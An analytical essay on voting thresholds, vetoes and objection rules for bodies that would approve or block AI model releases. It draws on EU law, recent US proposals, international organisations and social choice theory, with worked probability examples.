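Under Article 97 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*), the Commission must consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. The experts have no veto. The Commission then notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force only if neither objects.

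Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the number of votes needed. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. If only 600 attend, 361 is about 60 percent of those present. The Council, in which ministers represent the national governments, needs a qualified majority.

According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a qualified majority requires the support of 55 percent of the member states if the Commission proposed the measure, and 72 percent otherwise. In both cases, the supporting states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. With 27 members, 55 percent means 15 states and 72 percent means 20. The 72 percent threshold should apply to an objection to a Commission act, because the Commission does not propose the objection.

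Fifteen governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population can approve a law that the Commission has proposed, but they cannot stop a delegated act, because a Council objection requires 20 states. Eight states are therefore enough to block an objection, and fewer may be enough if they represent more than 35 percent of the population. For votes on Commission proposals, a blocking minority must include at least four states. Without this condition, Germany, France and Italy, which have nearly half of the EU's population, could block any such proposal by themselves.

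Parliament and the Council of the EU can object to delegated acts, much as 17 of 25 council members can overturn the committee in the example body. The Council of the EU needs a larger share of its members, 20 of 27, but opponents who fall short there can still seek a majority in Parliament. Both institutions have seldom objected. They also have an advantage in timing, because a delegated act takes effect only after the objection period ends or both have said they will not object. In the example body, a model may already have been released when the council votes.

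Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, but acts already in force remain valid. If neither objects to the lower computing threshold in time, revocation can prevent further changes, but reversing this one requires new legislation. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. The Commission therefore gets both its delegated act and its renewal if Parliament and the Council do nothing, whereas an alert reaches the AI Office only if panel members act.

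If the Commission designates the single model instead, Parliament and the Council have no right to object, and the Commission does not have to wait three months. This makes sense for urgent cases, since a legislature of 720 people is poorly placed to judge one model's test results. But it also means that the Commission faces a weaker political check when it singles out a company than when it changes a rule for everyone.

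### American proposals

Recent proposals in the United States cover the membership of an oversight body in much more detail than its voting rules. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund it and the government would back it, as with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point.

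At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. If a board could not agree, the developer could still release the model under the voluntary scheme, but might be unable to under the mandatory one.

TechCentral's account of the plan includes no approval threshold, quorum, or rule for reviews unfinished after 30 days. Without these rules, a majority of independent members is a weaker guarantee that they would control decisions. Suppose the board had nine seats, five of them independent, and five votes could approve a model. The independent members could approve a model on their own if they all agreed, but one of them could also join the other four members to approve it. If a majority of those present were enough and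 two independent members were absent, the remaining three would be outnumbered. If approval took six votes, the independent members would need support from at least one other member, so the other four could block approval by voting together.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a June essay for a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. A single administrator heads the FAA, so an AI agency that copied it closely would have no board and need no voting rule. It could act faster than a board, but the president's choice of one person would matter far more. A five-member commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could hold the same legal power but would need several members' votes to use it.

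Both men made their proposals in 2026, the year the US government showed that it could stop a model without a vote. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls a few days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable them worldwide and restored access two weeks later. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave this power in place. The administration would remain a veto player outside the standards board, able to withdraw a model from use even if all nine members had approved it.

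Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He is right that the outcome would not be legally binding, but a bad result could still worry a company's customers and insurers if the body published it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several private oversight bodies instead of one. The government would authorise and supervise them, and developers could choose whether to join. Each body would check whether its developers met a heightened standard of care, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over users' harmful misuse of their models. Ball wants to regulate companies rather than single models, because developers now update their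 models almost every week. A vote against a developer would remove this legal protection but would not stop it from releasing a model.

The voting rule inside each body matters less when there are several bodies, because a developer needs only one of them to accept it. Suppose three bodies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly certifying a careless developer, and their mistakes are independent. A careless developer that applies to all three has about a 49 percent chance of being certified by at least one (1 − 0.8³). The system could therefore be lenient even if each body had a strict approval threshold. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government could also bar a developer from applying to another body after one has refused it.

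Under the version of California's SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would give developers a defence in some lawsuits. The attorney general could also revoke an organisation's designation. The bill required the organisations to be independent of the AI industry, among other conditions, but did not specify how many board votes were needed to certify a developer. An organisation could therefore let two people approve a certification or require all of its directors to agree.

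### Weighted votes in international bodies

An international AI body would also have to decide whether every country gets the same number of votes. Forethought's survey cites a dataset of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45 percent decided by majority, 35 percent by unanimity and 20 percent by weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. Many used different rules for different questions. The survey is a self-described rough note by a non-specialist who relied partly on language models.

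States join an organisation more readily if they have a veto, but an organisation in which every member has one makes decisions slowly. Simple majorities are faster, but powerful states dislike them because a coalition of smaller states can outvote them. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes there. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, which Forethought also cites, those working under consensus rules rated their organisations worse at solving problems. This is evidence of frustration, but consensus rules may not be the cause, since organisations with harder problems may also be more likely to insist on consensus.

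Weighted voting appeals to powerful states, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, shows why. The EU has 45.6 percent of its votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 percent each. If an AI project copied these weights, the power to block would depend on the threshold:

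| Votes needed | What the EU needs to pass a motion | Can the EU block alone? | Other members needed to block without the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1 other member | No | 6 |
| Two thirds | 3 other members | Yes | 4 |
| 85% | 5 other members | Yes | 2 |
| 100% | All 6 other members | Yes | 1 |

Under a simple majority, the EU has no veto because the other six members together hold 54.6 percent of the votes. However, all six must vote together to defeat the EU, which needs only one ally to win. The six can split into yes and no votes in 64 ways, and the EU's vote decides the result in 62 of them. Each smaller member has a fifth of the EU's votes, but its vote decides the result in only two of the 64 ways the rest can split, a thirty-first as often as the EU's.

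Raising the threshold to two thirds gives the EU a veto without changing any member's share. It also helps the smaller members, because blocking a motion now takes four of them instead of all six. Under unanimity, any member can block a motion, so the EU's 45.6 percent share gives it no more blocking power than India's 9.1 percent. ITER itself requires unanimity for many matters, including its budget and the admission of new members. At the International Monetary Fund, major changes need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it has more than 15 percent.

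Some designs for AI oversight take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Its 35-member board normally decides by majority, but if a country breaks the rules, the agency can only report it to the UN Security Council. A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. An AI agency with the same structure could find a violation by simple majority, and one permanent member could then block any response. The agency's own voting rule would hardly matter if that member were the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are.

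The World Trade Organization goes to the other extreme in trade disputes, setting the threshold for objections at 100 percent. A panel decides by majority, and its final ruling stands unless every member state, including the one that won the case, agrees to reject it.

Forethought considers weighted voting feasible for a joint AI project among Western allies, but notes that states may accept unequal votes only where members contribute substantial money. An early agreement on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, shows how such a project could limit its largest member. The United States held more than half of the votes, but when members could not agree unanimously on an important decision, it needed partners with another 12.5 percent, which meant at least some European support. After 60 days, the additional share required for some of these decisions, including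 budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could reach without Europe. A similar rule in an AI project would give smaller partners two months to examine a model and argue for changes, after which they could no longer delay its release by voting together.

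## The case for simple majority

Most of the bodies described so far use a simple majority for at least some decisions. Three members of an Oversight Board panel can decide a case, 14 of the 27 member states on the EU's AI board can adopt an opinion, and 31 of 60 experts can send an alert. Supporters of simple majority would use it for nearly every decision an oversight body makes. In the example body, three of the five committee members could approve a model or revoke an approval, and 13 of the 25 council members, rather than 17, could overturn the committee.

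Much of the case for simple majority comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes into a single decision. According to Christian List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, the two best-known results in favour of majority rule are May's theorem, which is about fairness, and Condorcet's jury theorem, which is about getting the right answer.

### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are:

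- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** all members count equally, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats both options equally. If every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** gaining a vote never hurts an option, and if the vote was tied, one member's change of mind breaks the tie.

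*May's Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the proof with seven voters. Three favour one option, three favour the other and one abstains. Suppose the options are to release a model or refuse it, and release wins this vote. If the two camps then swap votes, neutrality requires refusal to win, because everyone has changed sides, but anonymity requires release to win again, because each option still has three votes. They cannot both win, so an even split must be a tie. If the seventh member then votes for release, positive responsiveness makes release the winner, and further votes for it cannot change that. The same reasoning applies to refusal, so the option with more votes always wins.

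Any other rule therefore breaks at least one condition. A chair's veto breaks anonymity because her vote counts for more than her colleagues'. Requiring four votes out of five for approval breaks neutrality because two members can block a release that three support, but two cannot approve a release that three oppose. The objection threshold of 17 out of 25 also breaks neutrality because it favours whatever the committee decided.

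A supermajority rule can be neutral if it applies to both options, for example if the committee needs four votes to approve a model and also four to refuse it. Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, point out that the common complaint about the conservative bias of supermajorities does not apply to such symmetrical rules. However, these rules often produce no verdict. This is a serious drawback when the decision concerns an AI model, because the model is either available or unavailable while the committee remains split, so the default outcome favours one side.

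The theorem covers only two options, and a committee will often have a third, such as releasing a model to a few vetted customers. With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one member prefers full release, then limited release, then refusal. A second prefers limited release, then refusal, then full release, and a third prefers refusal, then full release, then limited release. Full release beats limited release, limited release beats refusal, and refusal beats full release, each by two votes to one. Because every option loses to another, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

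Such a circle should be rare in release decisions, because the third member's ranking is unusual. She would rather refuse the model than release it, but would rather release it to everyone than to a few. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that no such circle can arise if the options lie along a line, here from most to least restrictive, and each member likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. If the number of members is odd, the option favoured by the middle member on that line then beats every alternative in a majority vote.

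### Condorcet's jury theorem

May's theorem applies even when members are only expressing tastes, but an oversight committee is usually trying to answer a factual question, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785 applies to such groups. If each member is more likely than not to be right, all are equally reliable, and they judge independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

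Suppose each member of the committee of five is right 70 percent of the time. All five are right in 16.8 percent of cases, exactly four in 36.0 percent and exactly three in 30.9 percent, so the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. With nine such members, the majority would be right 90.1 percent of the time, and with 25, 98.3 percent.

These figures also support letting 13 council members overturn the committee. Council members have usually studied the application less closely, so suppose each is right only 60 percent of the time. A majority of all 25 is still right in 84.6 percent of cases, slightly more often than the committee of five better-informed members. But if each council member is right only 55 percent of the time, their majority is right in only 69 percent of cases, less often than the committee.

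Condorcet's assumptions also favour simple majority over stricter thresholds. If a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone votes, no rule is right more often than simple majority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If each member is right 70 percent of the time, a five-member committee that needs four votes to approve a model rejects 97 percent of dangerous models but approves only 53 percent of safe ones. It is right in 75 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for a committee that needs three votes.

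Members also have less reason to vote against their own judgement under simple majority. A member's vote matters only when it changes the result. On a five-member body where three votes are enough, this happens when her four colleagues are split two against two, which gives her no evidence about who is right. If approval must be unanimous, her vote matters only when all four colleagues favour the release. A member with doubts may then conclude that four people are unlikely to be wrong and vote to release a model she would have rejected on her own.

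All of this depends on the members being better than chance. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 41 percent of the time and a majority of 25 only 31 percent. AI committees judge new risks and may not find out for years whether they were right, so nobody can confidently say that their members are right 70 percent of the time. It is also doubtful that members' judgments are independent, since those who rely on the same misleading test report may all make the same mistake.

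### The Rae–Taylor theorem

Members of an oversight body sometimes want different things because they weigh a model's benefits against its risks differently. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how many members of a community must agree before it adopts a policy, from the position of someone choosing the rule without knowing what anyone will want later.

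Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's answer. Of all k-of-n rules, simple majority gives a typical member the lowest chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. The proof assumes that members vote independently and that nobody knows their future preferences. For the committee of five, with each member equally likely to vote for or against, the chances are:

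| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approval | Chance that a given member is on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 19% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 47% |

If approval must be unanimous, a member who opposes a release always prevails, but one who supports it loses 15 times out of 16. Lowering the threshold below three does not help either. If two votes were enough to approve a model, a member would again be on the losing side 38 percent of the time, because opponents would lose too often.

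The theorem assumes that every defeat is equally bad. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when some people have more at stake than others, giving each person votes in proportion to their stake produces more total benefit than giving everyone an equal vote. Rae's argument therefore suits a body like the EU's board of member states, where each government speaks for its own interests, better than a panel of scientists. A scientist on such a panel is there to judge the risk correctly, so how often she gets her way should not matter. The people with the most at stake in a release may also have no seat on either body.

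### Ransom, responsibility and speed

Majoritarians also have practical arguments. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter on Econlib by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, argues that reaching a decision takes more time and effort as the share of the group that must agree grows. They regard this as the economic reason for accepting anything less than unanimity.

One drawback of higher thresholds is that they give members more power to bargain with their votes. Suppose a member of a five-person committee will vote for a release only if the developer pays for a research programme she favours. Under a unanimity rule, the other four must accept her demand or lose the release. Under a simple majority, any three of them can approve the model without her. A committee of five has ten possible groups of three, five groups of four and one group of five, so each increase in the threshold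 makes a member harder to replace. However, a simple majority also lets three members ignore the other two completely.

Simple majority also makes it easier to hold members responsible. If a committee approves a model by three votes to two and the model causes harm, the three who voted for it have to explain themselves. If approval takes four votes and the same split blocks a useful model, the three can blame the rule, and the two can say they only wanted more time. This argument depends on the committee publishing how each member voted.

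The argument from speed is strongest after a release. If attackers begin to use an approved model, simple majority lets three members suspend it without first persuading a fourth who doubts the reports.

### What writers on AI oversight recommend

Writers on AI oversight have mostly left the choice of threshold open. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists options including more than half of the votes, a qualified majority such as 67 percent or unanimity for certain decisions, and a relative majority, under which the option with the most votes wins even without half of them. It also mentions quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel. The paper does not pick a rule for ordinary decisions and says that no design suits every company, but it warns that if the required majority or the quorum is too high, the board may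 be unable to adopt some decisions, which "could bias the board towards inaction".

They also suggest that a company's directors could override the ethics board if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did. Taken literally, this means the margin of a vote matters even when a simple majority is enough to win it. If an ethics board of five blocks a release by three votes to two, or 60 percent, a company board of seven needs five votes to override it, because four votes are only 57 percent. If the ethics board is unanimous, all seven directors must agree. A bare majority of the ethics board can therefore act at once, but members who want their decision to last have a reason to win over more colleagues.

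Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory to the development of AI systems. They consider how the people affected by a system could authorise its use before development begins, either by a yes-or-no vote or by agreeing on measurements and binding limits that the finished system must meet, such as a maximum level of bias in software that filters job applications. They suggest setting numerical limits with methods based on the median, the middle value when all proposals are in order, to reduce the influence of extreme proposals and strategic voting.

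Suppose a test measures how often a model gives dangerous help, and a committee's five members propose maximum rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 percent. The median is 1 percent and the average is 2.7 percent. If the most permissive member exaggerates and proposes 50 percent, the average rises to 10.7 percent but the median stays at 1 percent.

A simple majority vote would also produce the median limit, 1 percent. A model with a rate of 0.8 percent would win a majority because it is within the limits proposed by three members (1, 2 and 10 percent). If approval took four votes, the limit would in effect be 0.5 percent, the second-strictest proposal. Choosing a voting threshold can therefore amount to choosing a safety limit.

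Bachmann and colleagues question whether anonymity, one of the conditions behind majority rule, is a sensible requirement for AI. They argue that a system may affect some people much more than others, and that a developer could satisfy the requirement by ignoring everyone equally.

### Unequal mistakes

The most serious objection to simple majority is that it treats release and refusal alike, which seems wrong if mistakenly choosing one is much worse than mistakenly choosing the other. Releasing a dangerous model may cause deaths or irreversible damage, while delaying a safe one usually wastes money and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that departing from this neutrality can be justified where there is a presumption in favour of one option, such as the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

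Supporters of supermajorities therefore do not have to dispute May's proof. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that breaking neutrality shows only that a rule favours one option and needs justification. For example, it argues that a higher threshold for public spending offsets the influence of special interests that push for it. The same could be true of AI releases, since a developer gains a great deal from approval while the risks fall on millions of people who take no part in the decision.

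Supporters of simple majority can reply that the burden of proof should be set by the standard of evidence rather than the number of votes required. A court can decide by majority and still require each judge to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, the committee's rules could forbid approval unless the developer has shown that the risk is below a set limit, and require members to vote no if they are unsure. Three votes would still be enough for approval, but each member would need stronger evidence to vote yes.

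A calculation suggests that this can work. Suppose that members who now favour 70 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones begin to demand stronger evidence. Each then favours only 52 percent of safe models and 16 percent of dangerous ones, which is roughly what one would expect if the strength of the evidence varies along a bell curve for each kind of model. With independent votes, the committee's results are:

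| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, original standard | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5, original standard | 53% | 3% |
| 3 of 5, stricter standard | 54% | 3% |

The stricter standard gives almost the same protection as requiring a fourth vote, and rejects almost the same number of safe models. But the committee can publish the standard, so developers know what they have to prove, and can make it stricter for models that pose greater risks. Unlike a fourth-vote requirement, it also does not let two members block every other decision the committee makes.

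However, a standard of evidence only works if members apply it honestly. As Bachmann and colleagues note, it may be unclear whether a finished system meets a limit everyone accepted beforehand, and the group may need another vote to settle this. Three members who want a release can then interpret the evidence generously. Requiring written reasons makes this harder to hide but does not prevent it. The reply is therefore convincing if the worry is honest error, but much weaker if the worry is that a developer has already won over three members, because those three cannot produce a fourth vote by reinterpreting the evidence.

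## The case for strict approval thresholds and individual vetoes

One reason to want stricter rules is that a developer might win over a bare majority of a committee. Supporters of such rules would require nearly all members to agree before the committee approves a dangerous technology, and some would give each member a veto. They accept that the committee will turn down some good models, because they think nobody should have to bear a serious risk on a vote of three to two.

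### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book available on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock weigh decision costs, which rise as more people have to agree, against external costs, the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against her interests. Supporters of simple majority rely only on the half of this theory that concerns decision costs.

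External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. They fall with each additional member who must agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, because members will block any decision that would harm them. Decision costs rise slowly at first and steeply near unanimity, as it becomes hard to replace a member who refuses with one who will agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

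Buchanan and Tullock draw curves and give no numbers. With invented figures for a committee of five, the trade-off might look like this:

| Votes needed | Decision cost | External cost, ordinary model | Total, ordinary model | Total if external costs are five times higher | Total if they are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 31 | 61 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 17 | 32 |
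| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | **10** | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | **12** |

Three votes are best for the ordinary model, four when the potential harm is five times greater, and all five when it is ten times greater. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that a person will not accept a rule far short of unanimity for decisions that could severely harm her. Their example is zoning, where changing a plot's permitted use may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. An AI committee could likewise require three votes for a minor update and five for a model with dangerous new abilities.

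The Econlib chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Suppose smoke from a factory damages nearby homes. If the damage exceeds the cost of cleaning the smoke, the homeowners can pay for the equipment and both sides will be better off. A change that does more good than harm can therefore win everyone's consent, as long as those who gain compensate those who lose. By this reasoning, a veto on a beneficial model should not last, because the developer could offer safeguards or insurance until the objector agreed.

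The argument works less well for AI, because most of the people a release could harm have no seat on the committee. A member's veto protects them only if she uses it on their behalf rather than to get something for herself. Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that never happen as a decision cost, so a useful model blocked by one stubborn member counts as a decision cost of a strict rule.

### The unilateralist's curse

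AI companies can in effect operate under a rule that lets any one member act for everyone. If five of them can build the same dangerous kind of model, the public faces the risk as soon as one releases it. Suppose all five want only what is good for the public, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41 percent.

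Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and gave the general formula. If N actors can each act alone and each has an independent chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless and the actors are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, because the outcome depends on whoever has the highest opinion of the project.

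In Bostrom and colleagues' main model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one actor working alone goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. They also give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

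Requiring all five companies to agree would reverse the effect and let the most cautious company decide. If each company has the same 10 percent chance of error, all five would misjudge a harmful release only once in 100,000 cases.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. He argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. On this reasoning, a strict threshold makes most sense at the last step before a model reaches the public, and much less sense for an early experiment that others will check.

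### What vetoes cost

The same calculation is also an argument against vetoes. Suppose any of five committee members can veto a model's release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good model harmful. The committee will then block about 41 percent of good models.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves call the two cases formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. They cite the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council's permanent members. Some of these vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do the most good.

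If each of the five members is wrong 10 percent of the time about both good and harmful models, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Votes needed to approve | Harmful models approved | Good models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five, which gives each of the five members a veto, blocks another 33 of every 100 good models and stops another 45 of every 100,000 harmful ones. Individual vetoes are therefore hard to justify as a protection against honest, independent mistakes. They are easier to defend as a protection against pressure or bribery, since a developer that has won over four members still has to win over the fifth.

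In Bostrom and colleagues' five-actor model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result because it follows the middle opinion rather than the extremes. They do not recommend vetoes as the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. The curse is a strong argument against letting one company go ahead alone, but it does not support giving each committee member a veto.

Members could also correct for the curse themselves. In a version of the model where projects are neither good nor bad on average, four actors who can each go ahead alone do best if they act only when their own estimate of a project's value is at least 1, the size of a typical error. By symmetry, four members who can each veto a project do best if they veto only when their estimate is −1 or lower. Armstrong likewise advises people who can each block a project to raise their estimate of its benefits. This would prevent many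 mistaken vetoes, though members who trust their colleagues too much may approve a model they should have stopped.

The historical record also complicates the case for restraining lone actors. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. They also mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical examples by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. The harm done by vetoes is even harder to judge from history, because a blocked invention leaves few traces.

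### A veto that takes five votes

Oversight bodies can reduce mistaken vetoes by limiting who can use a veto, on what grounds and for how long. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, develop this approach for AI research with military or surveillance uses. They would give universities, funders and others the power to stop the transfer or deployment of such research, while leaving researchers free to investigate and publish.

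Supporters of veto powers argue that ethical advice fails without a veto. Researchers, universities and funders can each blame the others for what happens. An institution that turns down military money is at a disadvantage to competitors that accept it, and a written ethics review can make people feel they have dealt with a problem even if nothing changes.

A simple model in the paper quantifies the first of these points. With six actors in a chain and a 95 percent chance of coordination for each, "effective enforceability" is about 13 percent without a veto and 100 percent with one. However, the model assumes 100 percent enforceability wherever a binding veto exists, so the second figure is not evidence of how well a real veto would work.

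The paper's precedents are better evidence. In the United States, for example, institutional review boards must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it starts and can halt it later. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with reducing abuses, but admit that they vary in quality and that some may serve their own institutions' interests.

They regard a veto in the hands of one person as dangerous, because that person may act from bias, politics or self-interest. Their sample charter for a university therefore gives the power to a committee of eight: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Its main safeguards are:

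- **Grounds:** the committee may act only on listed risks, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. The evidence must be credible and documented.
- **Votes:** any member can start a case, as can other faculty or outside community representatives, but a veto needs five of the eight votes.
- **Reasons:** the committee has 30 days to decide and must publish its reasons in writing.
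- **Appeal:** a separate board that includes outside experts can reverse a veto because of an error of fact or procedure.
- **Review:** the committee reconsiders every veto each year.

If each of the committee's eight members has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, and blocking takes five votes, the committee blocks a good project about 0.04 percent of the time. If any one member could block it, the figure would be 57 percent. But under the five-vote rule, a harmful project goes ahead if at least four members wrongly think it harmless, which happens about 0.5 percent of the time at the same error rate.

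The institution can veto the project, but the committee needs an ordinary majority to stop it, and a tie lets it proceed. Sahoo and colleagues also want the communities most at risk to hold veto power directly, but under their charter the two community representatives need three more votes to stop a project.

The yearly review also needs a default outcome, which the charter does not specify. If lifting a veto takes five votes, four members can keep it in force even though they could not pass it again. If the veto instead expires unless five members renew it, four members can end it, and its supporters must find a majority again each year.

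Sahoo and colleagues also answer the objection that a hostile government could take over the veto and use it to suppress research. They argue, plausibly, that narrow grounds for a veto, published reasons and appeals would make this harder. They add that the only alternative is no governance, but this overlooks other options, including the export controls they cite as a success. They answer the objection that vetoes cause delay by saying that 30 to 60 days is little in research that takes years, though the same delay would matter more to a company that updates its models almost every week.

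### A veto for every government

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed security processor that would accompany each powerful AI chip and could restrict what the chip computes. The restrictions would arrive as software updates, and in the basic design, a chip accepts an update only if every "approver" has signed it. Each approver, probably a major state or group of states, would therefore have a veto over new rules.

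The alternative is a k-of-n rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist it, because a coalition with enough votes could slow down the chips that a rival depends on, or force the rival to share its technology. A state would be safe from this only if it had enough votes to block decisions alone, which would amount to a veto. But Aarne and Petrie also see an advantage in k-of-n rules, since a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if none of them knew which state would be restrained.

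Giving every committee member a veto over releases lets the most cautious member set the standard, whereas giving every state a veto over new restrictions lets the state most willing to take risks set it. Aarne and Petrie note that adding approvers protects better against abuse but slows agreement and can make the rules more permissive.

Expiry dates create a further difficulty. In the basic design, each set of rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months, so that everybody has to install the latest version. If the chips locked down whenever the approvers failed to agree on new rules, any one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority of approvers could extend the old rules. What a single approver can achieve by refusing to sign depends on these details:

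| What happens without a unanimous update | What one approver can do by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
| The chips lock down when the old rules expire | Shut down all the chips |
| A majority can extend the old rules | Block changes, but not shut down the chips if a majority extends the rules |
| The chips switch to a restrictive baseline | Limit all the chips to the baseline |

One option is to let any single approver extend the rules, but this could allow cheating. After everyone had agreed on stricter rules, one state could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

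The last row of the table describes what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. It would always permit some uses, such as small-scale computing, and they compare it to a bill of rights. A k-of-n rule would then be easier to accept, because a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. However, they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of the most advanced research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

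They also discuss leaving in place the power to shut everything down, so that AI development could continue only while every major power consented. They suggest this would be more practical if it applied only to chips for research and development, while the chips that run existing models reverted to the baseline.

A committee could use a similar fallback to make its members' vetoes less damaging. For example, a single veto could stop a general release but still let the developer offer the model to a few vetted customers. With the error rates used above, members would still veto 41 percent of good models, but the developers could keep testing those models and earn some money from them.

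### The right to stop

A veto on starting prevents a project from beginning until the veto holder agrees, while a right to stop allows someone to interrupt it after it has begun. In some hazardous industries every worker has this right to stop, known as stop-work authority. The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) requires offshore operators to include stop-work authority in their safety programmes.

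Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require operators to let everyone on site stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume when one designated person, who has "ultimate work authority" on the facility, decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. The operator must record this decision in writing.

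When one person can stop the work but somebody else decides how long it stops, a mistake does much less harm. Suppose any member of a five-member committee can suspend a model that is already in use, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of an unnecessary suspension is still 41 percent, but if the chair lifts the suspension after three days, the average loss is a little over one day of use.

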